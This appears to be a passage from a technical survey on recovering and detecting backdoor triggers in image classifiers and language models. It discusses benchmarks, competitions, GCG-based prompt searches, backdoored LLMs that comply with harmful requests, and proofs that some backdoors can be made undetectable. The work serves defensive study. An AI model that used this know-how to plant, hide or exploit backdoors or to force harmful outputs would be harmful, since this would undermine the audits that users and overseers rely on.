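Suppose an auditor runs a patch search 20 times on a traffic-sign classifier for the class "keep right", a white arrow on a blue disc. Thirteen runs return a yellow block with a dark edge and some scattered green pixels. Five return a small white arrow on blue. The last two return patterns like static, which work on 95% of the search images but only 8% of new ones, so the auditor discards them. The table gives invented results for the yellow block and the white arrow.

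| Test | Yellow patch | Arrow patch |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the search images | 98% | 92% |
| Success on 1,000 new images | 94% | 81% |
| Success on new images with added noise | 88% | 69% |
| Success in five clean models | 2–5% | 70–79% |
| Success in clean models of other architectures | 1–4% | 58–74% |
| Overlap with neurons that normally identify "keep right" | 12% | 74% |

The arrow patch is a natural backdoor. It works nearly as well in clean models as in the suspect model, and it uses the features that identify a real keep-right sign. Tests with noise and new images didn't reveal this, because the arrow is a bold pattern that works on most signs.

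To check the yellow patch, the auditor repeats the search on the five clean models, and none of the results contains a yellow block. The strongest patches of the same size are white arrows, which work on 72% to 81% of new images, compared with 94% for the yellow patch in the suspect model. Erasing the green pixels leaves the yellow patch's success rate at 94%, so they are probably filler. Erasing the dark edge lowers the rate to 90%, and erasing the yellow block lowers it to 4%. The block alone works on 89% of images.

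The auditor can now report that the suspect model has an unusual weakness to yellow blocks. These tests can't show whether the trigger is a square, a sticky note or a yellow flower, or whether anyone planted it deliberately. If the training photographs came from a town where keep-right signs carry a yellow maintenance sticker, training without any tampering could have produced the same weakness. Clean models trained on those photographs would show it too, but the auditor's five clean models might have been trained on different ones.

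Five clean models are also a small sample. If one clean model in ten had a patch as strong as the yellow one, the auditor would have a 59% chance of seeing none in five. The auditor would need 29 clean models to bring that chance below 5%.

The search may have missed other triggers. If each run had a 5% chance of finding a second planted trigger, all 20 runs would miss it 36% of the time. The auditor could block the yellow patch and search again, but a round that finds nothing makes another trigger less likely without ruling it out.

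### Whether repair needs the planted trigger

Someone who only wants to repair the model may not need to know which pattern the attacker used. MESA's generated triggers repaired models almost as well as the planted ones, and random images can also weaken a backdoor when the auditor knows the target class.

The argument fails when the recovered trigger covers too little of the region. The 51.4% in Qiao and colleagues' test came from retraining on a pattern that worked but was a poor substitute for the planted trigger. Checking the repair with the recovered pattern would not reveal the problem, because the model has just learned to ignore that pattern. The auditor needs to run a new search on the repaired model.

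It also fails when the candidate is a natural backdoor, because the repair may then remove the wrong weakness. When Tao and colleagues retrained a clean model against natural patches, the patches' success rate fell from 94.99% to 26.93%. But triggers made from half of another image still worked every time, and a sunrise-like style change still worked on 73.28% of images. An auditor who retrained the invented traffic-sign model only on the arrow patch might likewise leave the yellow trigger in place.

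A related failure occurs when the trigger overlaps with ordinary features. In an example from *Isolate Trigger*, a trigger placed on a picture of Leonardo DiCaprio makes a face recognition model answer "Hugh Jackman". Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct Jackman's face instead of the trigger. Retraining on that result would teach the model to ignore some of the features it needs to recognise Jackman, and might leave the trigger working. The paper reports that more precise reconstruction was associated with better repair.

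*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* challenges the view more broadly. It tested three repair methods on models with four kinds of backdoor. Even where repair had reduced the planted trigger's success to the level of guessing, other triggers still worked more than 90% of the time. To find them, the paper first measures how the planted trigger moves a model's features on average,

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

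where each $\mu$ is the mean feature vector of a set of images. It then adjusts each image within a small limit to raise

$$J(x) = -\ell\big(y_t, f(x)\big) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x),\, d\rangle$$

where $y_t$ is the target class, $\varphi(x)$ is the image's feature vector and $\beta$ here sets how strongly the search follows the backdoor's direction.

The 90% success rate doesn't show that the backdoor survived, because the search makes a separate change to each image, and attacks of that kind usually succeed on clean models too. The paper's better evidence is that ordinary adversarial attacks, which were not designed to follow $d$, could also move the features in that direction. But $d$ mainly raises the target class's score, and so does any successful attack aimed at that class. Repeating the measurement on clean models would show how much of the agreement with $d$ is due to the backdoor.

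Some tasks require the planted trigger itself, however well the repair works. An operator who wants to know whether anyone has already used the backdoor has to search old inputs for the attacker's pattern. If that pattern is a checkerboard, searching for its inverse would find nothing.

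## How often do these methods recover a trigger that is known to be there?

Recovery rates depend mostly on the kind of trigger. In one test on an image classifier, the best generated pictures let people identify a planted object about four times in five, but hardly helped them identify a planted visual style. In a competition on language models, entrants found phrases that produced almost every hidden output, but these phrases resembled the planted ones only about as much as random sentences did.

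### Three scores that can disagree

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can check a method's results against what they planted. They can test whether the method correctly separates backdoored models from clean ones. They can also measure the attack success rate of the candidate trigger it produces, or how closely that candidate resembles the planted trigger.

A method can do well on one of these scores and poorly on another. T-Miner, for example, flagged every backdoored text classifier in its main test but rarely recovered the whole trigger phrase. A 2022 competition had separate tracks for detecting backdoored models, predicting the target label and reconstructing the trigger (Mazeika, 2023).

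Resemblance is the hardest of the three to measure, since a pixel-by-pixel comparison would reject even MESA's inverse checkerboard.

### Twelve triggers in one image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues asked people to judge the methods' results. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50, a standard classifier with 1,000 classes, and gave each trigger its own randomly chosen target class.

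Four triggers were patches: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each patch covered about 8% of the picture and had blurred edges so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp outline. Another four were styles, which gave the whole picture the look of a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. The last four were natural features: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. For these, Casper and colleagues changed the labels of some training images that already contained the object, without editing the images.

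The patches had attack success rates of 92% to 98%, the styles 82% to 100%, and the natural features only 31% to 43%. Half of the patches and styles worked on just one source class. The green star, for example, made the network label wallets as orangutans but wasn't meant to affect other pictures. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues then ran seven existing methods for synthesising inputs. TABOR searches for a mask as Neural Cleanse does, but with extra penalties on the recovered pattern. Four methods were versions of feature visualisation, which draws an image that activates chosen neurons. They target either the output for one class or ten inner neurons that strongly affect it, and they build the image either from waves (Fourier) or with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (CPPN). The adversarial patch method optimises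 a patch's pixels directly while varying the background picture and the patch's position. Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) adjusts the internal activations of a pretrained image generator until the generator draws a patch that makes the tested network predict the target class.

They added two methods of their own. RFLA-Gen retrains the generator, which can then supply many patches instead of one. SNAFUE starts with patches from the generator and looks for natural pictures that produce similar activations in the suspect model. In the experiments they describe in most detail, SNAFUE searched a library of 265,457 pictures, kept the 300 closest matches and chose the ten that most increased the target class's probability.

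For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for every trigger and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Each of the middle columns is an average over four triggers.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
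|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target class, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target class, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA, adjusted activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

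The three methods that use a pretrained generator scored 71% to 80% on natural features, while the next best method scored 45%. These three had no such advantage on patches, where the best method did not use a pretrained generator. We would expect this pattern from the generator prior.

A trigger's attack success rate poorly predicted how easily people could identify it. The natural features were the weakest triggers, but the best methods recovered them more often than any other kind. The styles worked almost every time, but no method recovered them reliably. A style changes the whole picture, while most of these methods draw a patch or a separate image. A natural feature such as a fork is also easier to recognise than a style such as the texture of elephant skin.

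Many scores were too low to come from guessing. In 25 of the 108 combinations of method and trigger, at most 4% of people chose correctly. Random guessing would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the pictures must often have led people to a particular wrong answer. Similar methods could also produce very different results. For the fork, 98% of people chose correctly with pictures from the adjusted generator, but only 1% did with those from RFLA-Gen.

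Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the people with CLIP. CLIP's confidence in the correct option averaged between 6% and 21%, depending on the method. An auditor can't yet rely on CLIP to interpret the pictures, at least on this evidence from 2023.

A separate test covered 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image. The tools were run on pictures that contained the trigger patches, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Synthesising the trigger is harder in principle, because the auditor has no example of it, but this approach gave people more useful information than the highlighting tools did.

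### The follow-up competition

The same benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to beat the 49% success rate that people achieved when they saw the pictures from all nine methods. They could also try to identify four more natural-feature triggers that the organisers kept secret.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of RFLA-Gen. The team retrained an image generator to draw patches that produced the target class without resembling it. They also compared the suspect model's predictions with those of a clean model. If a planted spoon trigger makes a network classify images as lawn mowers, for instance, the network may also confuse lawn mowers with classes that look like spoons.

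The secret triggers were a harder and more realistic test, because entrants had to name the object without a list of options. The table shows their guesses.

| Entry | Spoon (target: lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Moore's team | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
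| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, even though the planted objects worked on only 18% to 40% of images. Some of the wrong guesses look like natural associations with the target class. A barrel is shaped like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear beside a punching bag.

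A clean model helps to filter out such associations, and both entries with four correct answers used one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, doesn't generate images. A language model supplies a list of words, and CLIP turns each word $c$ into a list of numbers $e(c)$. A learned matrix $W$ translates those numbers into the suspect model's activations. The score for target class $t$ is

$$S(c) = \nabla_a f_t(a)\cdot W e(c)$$

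where $f_t(a)$ is the class's output for activations $a$. A high score means that moving the activations towards the concept raises the model's output for the class. TextCAVs repeats the calculation for a clean model and ranks the words by the difference. "Boxing gloves" should score highly in both models and drop down the list, while "potted plant" should score highly only in the suspect one.

Moore's team searched for a patch by gradient descent, had a CLIP-based model describe it, and used a diffusion model to redraw it from the description. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks this entry second on the 12 public triggers, and Casper and colleagues found its pictures the most realistic of the four.

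The descriptions show how realism can mislead, since the wrong ones are just as fluent as the right ones. Carnegie Mellon's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) lists a fork on a plate for the fork trigger and three donuts in a bag for the donut trigger. But it lists a plate of food with bananas for the elephant-skin style and a dog standing in grass for the jaguar style. The jaguar trigger's target class was the vizsla, a breed of dog, so the search had probably generated the target class instead of the trigger.

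Casper and colleagues conclude from the 2023 tests and the competition that people can now rediscover all the patch and natural-feature triggers with at least one method, but that style triggers remain hard to find.

### Recovering planted phrases from a language model

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 set a similar task for language models. The organisers trained Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to produce 100 target strings, each in response to any of ten trigger phrases. In one example, an ordinary sentence about investing in a company made the model write a command that tampers with a Linux system file.

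Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the 800 triggers for the other 80. The rules on CodaLab, which hosted the leaderboards, allowed 20 guesses per target, each between 5 and 50 tokens long.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the two scores that decided the ranking. Resemblance is called recall. For a target with planted triggers $Y$ and guesses $X$, it is

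$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\ \max_{x\in X}\ \text{BLEU}(x,y)$$

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. One score uses it to compare each planted trigger with the closest guess, so a method has to recover all ten triggers to score 1. The other score, REASR, uses BLEU to compare the model's output with the target string, and is close to an attack success rate.

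| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| GBDA | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| UAT | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| ARCA | 7.7% | 35.8% |
| GCG, standard code | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| GCG, winning team | 16.7% | 98.7% |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 14–17% | – |

All the named methods search for a prompt directly, using the model's gradients. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements could improve the prompt at each position. It then tests a random selection of these replacements on the model, keeps the best one, and repeats, so it doesn't need to feed the model a blend of tokens.

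Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, explain how their winning version got from a REASR of about 7% to nearly 100%. The usual search maximises the average log probability of the target's tokens, but one unlikely token is enough to send the output in another direction. Suppose one prompt gives the four tokens of a target probabilities of 100%, 100%, 100% and 20%, while another gives each of them 60%. The first prompt has the better average, with a loss of 0.40 against 0.51, but the model will probably write something else at the fourth token. The second prompt always works if the model picks the most likely token each time. The team therefore used a smooth version of

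$$\max_i\big\{-\log p(t_i\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\big\}$$

which concentrates on the least likely token. Tuning GCG's other settings cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17.

None of this helped the team find the planted phrases. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a random baseline of 14%. If the winners had recovered some triggers exactly and only matched this baseline on the rest, a recall of 16.7% would mean they recovered about 3% of the triggers exactly. Straznickas and colleagues say that nobody identified the planted triggers at all.

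When the auditor knows the exact output, a prompt that produces it is little guide to the planted one, as the gap between 98.7% and 16.7% shows. So many prompts are possible that a strong search can find one that forces the known string. The same search might well succeed on the original Pythia model, in which case a high REASR wouldn't even be evidence of a backdoor.

When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a planted trigger, in about 67% of cases it found a nearby prompt that made the target more likely. In the model from the practice phase, it did so in 94.5% of cases. A search that maximises the target's probability will therefore tend to move away from the planted phrase even if it starts there. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, but none separated the planted phrases from other prompts.

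The search was much faster when it started from a known trigger for a completely different target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. This unexpected result suggests that the planted phrases have something in common. The winners sped up their search this way, but an auditor with no known trigger couldn't.

The entrants had other advantages that an auditor normally lacks, including the full list of hidden outputs and the model's original weights. But the competition didn't test whether entrants could tell if a model had a backdoor, which Straznickas and colleagues think is likely to be much easier than finding the exact trigger.

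### A benchmark from July 2026

The problem persists with more recent models. In a LessWrong post from July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored language models, made from six base models in the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors either make the model comply with harmful requests or change the sentiment of its answers.

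Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass an ordinary audit. It must therefore keep its general abilities and behave reasonably when the trigger is absent. They assume that the auditor has the weights but not the training data, and knows what the attacker wanted the model to do. In their view, an auditor without that last piece of knowledge has no chance, because models contain countless harmless instructions that work like triggers. (Microsoft's scanner is a partial exception.)

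Their own backdoors only partly met these criteria. Accuracy hardly changed on three standard tests, but on TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness, the changes ranged from −7.5 to +10 percentage points. The models also became easier to manipulate with ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

This side effect makes the models easier to flag but their triggers harder to identify. Hughes and colleagues added thousands of tokens, one at a time, to harmful requests and measured how often the model complied. The planted token usually had a high success rate, often above 90%, but so did many others. In the backdoored Qwen model, the planted token ranked near the middle of the list.

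GCG never recovered the planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. Hughes and colleagues then rewarded the search for changing the model's "refusal direction", a pattern in its activations associated with declining a request. The resulting prompts worked more often, but recovery stayed at 0%.

The most successful method that Hughes and colleagues tested recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. GCG uses only the gradient, while the new method also uses curvature, which measures how the gradient changes. They expected a jailbreak to weaken the model's refusal, and a planted trigger to disconnect the refusal from the weights that normally produce it. They scored each token by how strongly it disconnected the refusal from those weights, and combined this score with the token's effect on refusal.

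The comparison with GCG somewhat favors the curvature method, which scans a vocabulary and can find a one-token trigger by ranking it first, while GCG has to assemble a suffix. A phrase of several tokens would be much harder to find by scanning. But plain scanning also included the planted token among its candidates and often failed to distinguish it from the others, so the curvature score probably does capture something specific to planted triggers.

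### What the TrojAI programme concluded

IARPA's TrojAI programme compared detectors mainly by how well they could tell whether a model had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues rank trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, and that ranking therefore mainly reflects how well inversion detects backdoors. Neither their conclusion nor DISTIL's accuracy on TrojAI's image classifiers implies that the recovered patterns matched the planted ones.

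In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) look for triggers in language models by narrowing down the vocabulary, searching for phrases using the model's output scores, and then verifying each candidate. They verify candidates with reworded prompts that keep the same meaning and with deliberate disturbances, to separate real triggers from other strings that happen to work. This is presumably because a planted trigger should survive changes to the surrounding text better than a string optimised for one prompt. They tested the method on TrojAI models, among others, and call the verification stage critical, a view supported by the results of the 2023 challenge.

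### What limits these tests

Researchers chose nearly all of these triggers to suit the test. Casper and colleagues wanted objects that the general public would recognise, because people had to pick them from a list. A real attacker has no reason to choose triggers that are easy to recognise. The 2022 competition partly addressed this by having one group of entrants design backdoors that were hard to detect. The organisers used the winning design to make the models for the final round.

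Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so these triggers may be much easier to find than ordinary faults. They also caution that 12 triggers and one type of survey are a narrow basis for judging a method.

These tests include few or no clean models. Survey participants knew that one of the eight options was right, and they would have had to pick one even if the pictures had come from a clean network. The surveys therefore can't show how often a method suggests a trigger that doesn't exist. The 2023 challenge also scored entrants only on models with planted triggers.

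False alarms matter more in practice than in a test set where half the models have backdoors. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoors while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. For every 1,000 models, it would flag an average of about 50 clean ones and 0.9 backdoored ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. A test with only 20 clean models can't rule out a 5% false-alarm rate.

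Researchers also often tune their methods on models like the ones in the test. Entrants in the 2023 challenge practised on 200 triggers from the same model they had to search. Mirzaei and colleagues tuned DISTIL on TrojAI's training models. At SaTML, the 12 main triggers were public, so entrants could adjust their methods knowing the answers. Four others were secret, but all four were everyday objects, so the competition included no blind test of patches or styles.

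## When must the search fail?

A search for a trigger must fail, except by luck, when only the complete trigger has an effect the auditor can measure. The generators described so far all use gradients or scores to learn which candidates work better. If every wrong candidate scores the same, a generator can only guess.

Many triggers work even when only part of the trigger is present, which is how T-Miner could find "stuffed" without the rest of the planted phrase. But suppose a backdoor responds only to an exact sequence of four words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000⁴, or 6.25 × 10¹⁸, possible sequences. The table shows how long an auditor would need to try every possibility at a million queries a second, depending on what produces a measurable change.

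| What changes the model's output | Most queries needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct word | 200,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| Each correct half of the phrase | 5 billion | 83 minutes |
| Only the whole phrase | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 198,000 years |

On average the auditor would find the phrase halfway through, which is little comfort in the last case.

Access to the weights can restore the signal. Suppose one neuron counts how many of the four trigger words are present, and the output changes only when the count reaches four. An auditor who watches that neuron can see the count rise with each correct word, even though the output stays the same until all four are present. The memory extraction method of Bullwinkel and colleagues requires no guessing, provided the model has memorised the trigger. The harder question is whether an attacker can hide the signal even from someone who has the weights.

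### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering the application slightly. The bank wants to know whether its classifier has this backdoor.

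Their black-box result covers an auditor who can only query the model, and it applies to any classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, an attacker can make a backdoored version of the classifier such that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the two versions differ. (An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Unlimited guessing would still work eventually.)

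Reading the weights doesn't help to find a trigger in this case either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues didn't try to hide this backdoor from someone who inspects the model, so an auditor might notice something odd in the network. But without the key, the auditor still couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor.

The white-box result is stronger but much narrower. It shows that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even given the complete network and the training data. The proof applies to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random weights. For one kind, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as much post-quantum cryptography does, and for the other, that it is hard to detect a sparse pattern hidden in random data. In both cases, the attacker runs the agreed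 training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers.

None of this proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the weights of an ordinarily trained network. Gradient descent changes such a network's random initial weights, which is why Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof needs a known random distribution of honest weights for comparison, which nobody has for pretrained models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports experiments in which defences that examine the weights failed on modern networks, but it leaves the formal proof open. The 2022 paper shows that some backdoors defeat every efficient detector, which is compatible with detecting most of the others, so its own summary, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is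 impossible, is too broad.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box constructions. Even without the key, anyone can find changes to the input that work at least as well as the backdoor's. A search on such a network would return adversarial examples, but these couldn't show that anyone had tampered with the network, because no efficient test can.

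The paper's own result applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Unlike a usual trigger, the backdoor makes two clearly different inputs produce almost the same output. Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker knows some of the pairs in the backdoored network. Even a test with unlimited computing power could distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones only slightly better than chance, and its advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

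### What poisoned data can install

These constructions all require control over the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many attackers can only add poisoned examples to a training set. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such attackers can't achieve the same kind of secrecy if the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels.

Training on poisoned data uses labelled examples to learn a rule for which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a working copy of that rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker's training can't learn it either, so the backdoor won't work on new inputs.

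Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. With an easy rule (whether the number in one secret position was at least 512), the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. With a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, the level of chance. The backdoored models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, because they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

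The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor running a search lacks. Without examples, the auditor has no realistic chance of guessing an exact four-word phrase, though a few would make it easy to learn. Kaneko accepts this limit and describes getting representative examples as the only remaining barrier.

### When a backdoor is just another feature

A search can also fail because the auditor cannot define success. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the data or the attack.

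In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection. A classifier trained on the result was more likely to call other things cats when they wore hats. Every poisoned picture still showed a cat labeled "cat", and some real cats wear hats. The researchers also found a trigger in the unmodified collection. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier answer "tennis ball", much like the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in clean models. An auditor who wants to flag the hat but not the tennis ball needs to know where each came from, and the pictures alone don't contain that information.

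Every defence therefore has to assume something. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and other methods assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's activations. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature $\phi$ as

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

where $g_\phi(k)$ is the model's average output on examples with the feature when $k$ training examples contain it. A feature is strong if one more example changes the model a lot. They defend the assumption by pointing out that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

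The assumption held in seven of eight tests on CIFAR-10. It failed in a test with heavy poisoning, where the model had already learned the trigger so thoroughly that one more example made no difference. Measuring strength on smaller samples of the training set fixed this. Removing the most suspicious examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. But estimating the strengths required the training set and 100,000 trained models per test, so an auditor who has only a finished model can't use this method.

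The hat and the tennis ball are only examples, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem. It considers detectors that must work against every attack whose poisoned examples are sufficiently different from clean ones, with some overlap allowed. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, every such detector does no better than guessing on at least one combination of clean data and attack, even if it has the training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data.

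With finitely many possible inputs, universal detection requires a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of their number. For 32 × 32 colour pictures with 256 levels per colour, the number of training pictures required would have about 3,700 digits. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. For example, the theorem no longer applies if an auditor assumes that the trigger is a small patch.

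### Waiting for the attacker to use the trigger

An auditor who can't find the trigger might still recognise it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and an original function $f$ from some class of functions. Chance then picks the trigger $x^*$ from $D$, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class that satisfies

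$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class, and otherwise can't. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's own answers, repeats this with fresh samples, and compares the majority's answer on the given input with the suspect function's. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 misses all the affected inputs about 82% of the time, so most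 of the new functions don't learn the backdoor. The rarity that makes a trigger hard to find by search therefore helps this defence. For very flexible classes such as large neural networks, though, the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

A defender with limited computing power can still win if the class is efficiently learnable. But the class of all reasonably small logical circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, exist. For such circuits, the defender can do barely better than chance, even when given the trigger.

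Sometimes defence is easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and only about one random input in a million reaches a given endpoint 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve such a deep endpoint, so the defender can reject inputs that reach one. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences that examine how a network reaches its answer, but have few examples. Their results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random, because inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose it.

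Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how to remove backdoors without detecting them. They explain the idea with a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of its inputs wrong. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result nearly always gives the correct sum. An attacker who corrupted the program's answer for $x+y$ gains nothing, because the program never receives that input. The proofs cover tasks where the true answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones, and nobody has shown that recognising traffic signs is such a task.

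### What an empty search shows

Suppose a generator writes $n$ independent prompts and none of them sets off a backdoor. If each prompt has a probability $p$ of doing so, an empty result has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 10,000 prompts, the bound is 0.03%, or about one prompt in 3,300.

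This bound applies only to prompts from that generator. If it writes random four-word phrases and the model has the exact-match trigger from the start of this section, the true hit rate is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The bound of 0.03% is correct, but the attacker, who knows the phrase, can trigger the hidden behaviour every time. The 10,000 prompts covered less than two in a million billion of the possible phrases, so the auditor was practically certain to find nothing whether or not the model had a backdoor. The empty result is therefore almost no evidence either way.

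The calculation also requires independent prompts from a fixed generator. A search that adjusts each prompt after seeing the last response doesn't produce independent prompts, so the auditor would have to stop training the generator and draw a fresh batch. If the model picks its words at random, one response per prompt may not be enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries that produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more attempts.

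The bound is more useful when the prompts come from real users' conversations, because it then limits how often ordinary use sets off the behaviour. A rate of 0.03% would still allow 300 cases a day in a service that receives a million prompts a day. Much lower rates are hard to measure by sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when a behaviour is much rarer than $1/n$, the count in $n$ samples is almost always zero, so the auditor can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says that plain sampling can't measure probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and warns that large-scale use can make such events certain to happen eventually.

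An auditor can learn more from a search that finds nothing by first planting backdoors in comparable models and counting how many the same search finds. If it finds 90% of planted one-word triggers, finding nothing in the suspect model cuts the odds of a backdoor like those by a factor of about ten. That result gives little information about four-word triggers unless the auditor planted some of those too.

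### Whether real backdoors are this bad

The usual reply to these worst cases is that installed backdoors are cruder. A network that learns a trigger from examples tends to respond to similar inputs too, as many of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models did, and these responses can guide a search. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), trigger words other than the planted ones also produced harmful responses in several kinds of backdoor. The trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

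Kaneko provides the most direct evidence. He trained language models to write a fixed sentence only when a prompt contained all of $k$ chosen strings. The training data included counterexamples, which were prompts with some of the strings missing. He then ran PICCOLO, the phrase search described earlier, and used its candidates to collect labelled examples from the backdoored model. A second model trained on these examples distinguished triggered prompts from others with at most 5% error.

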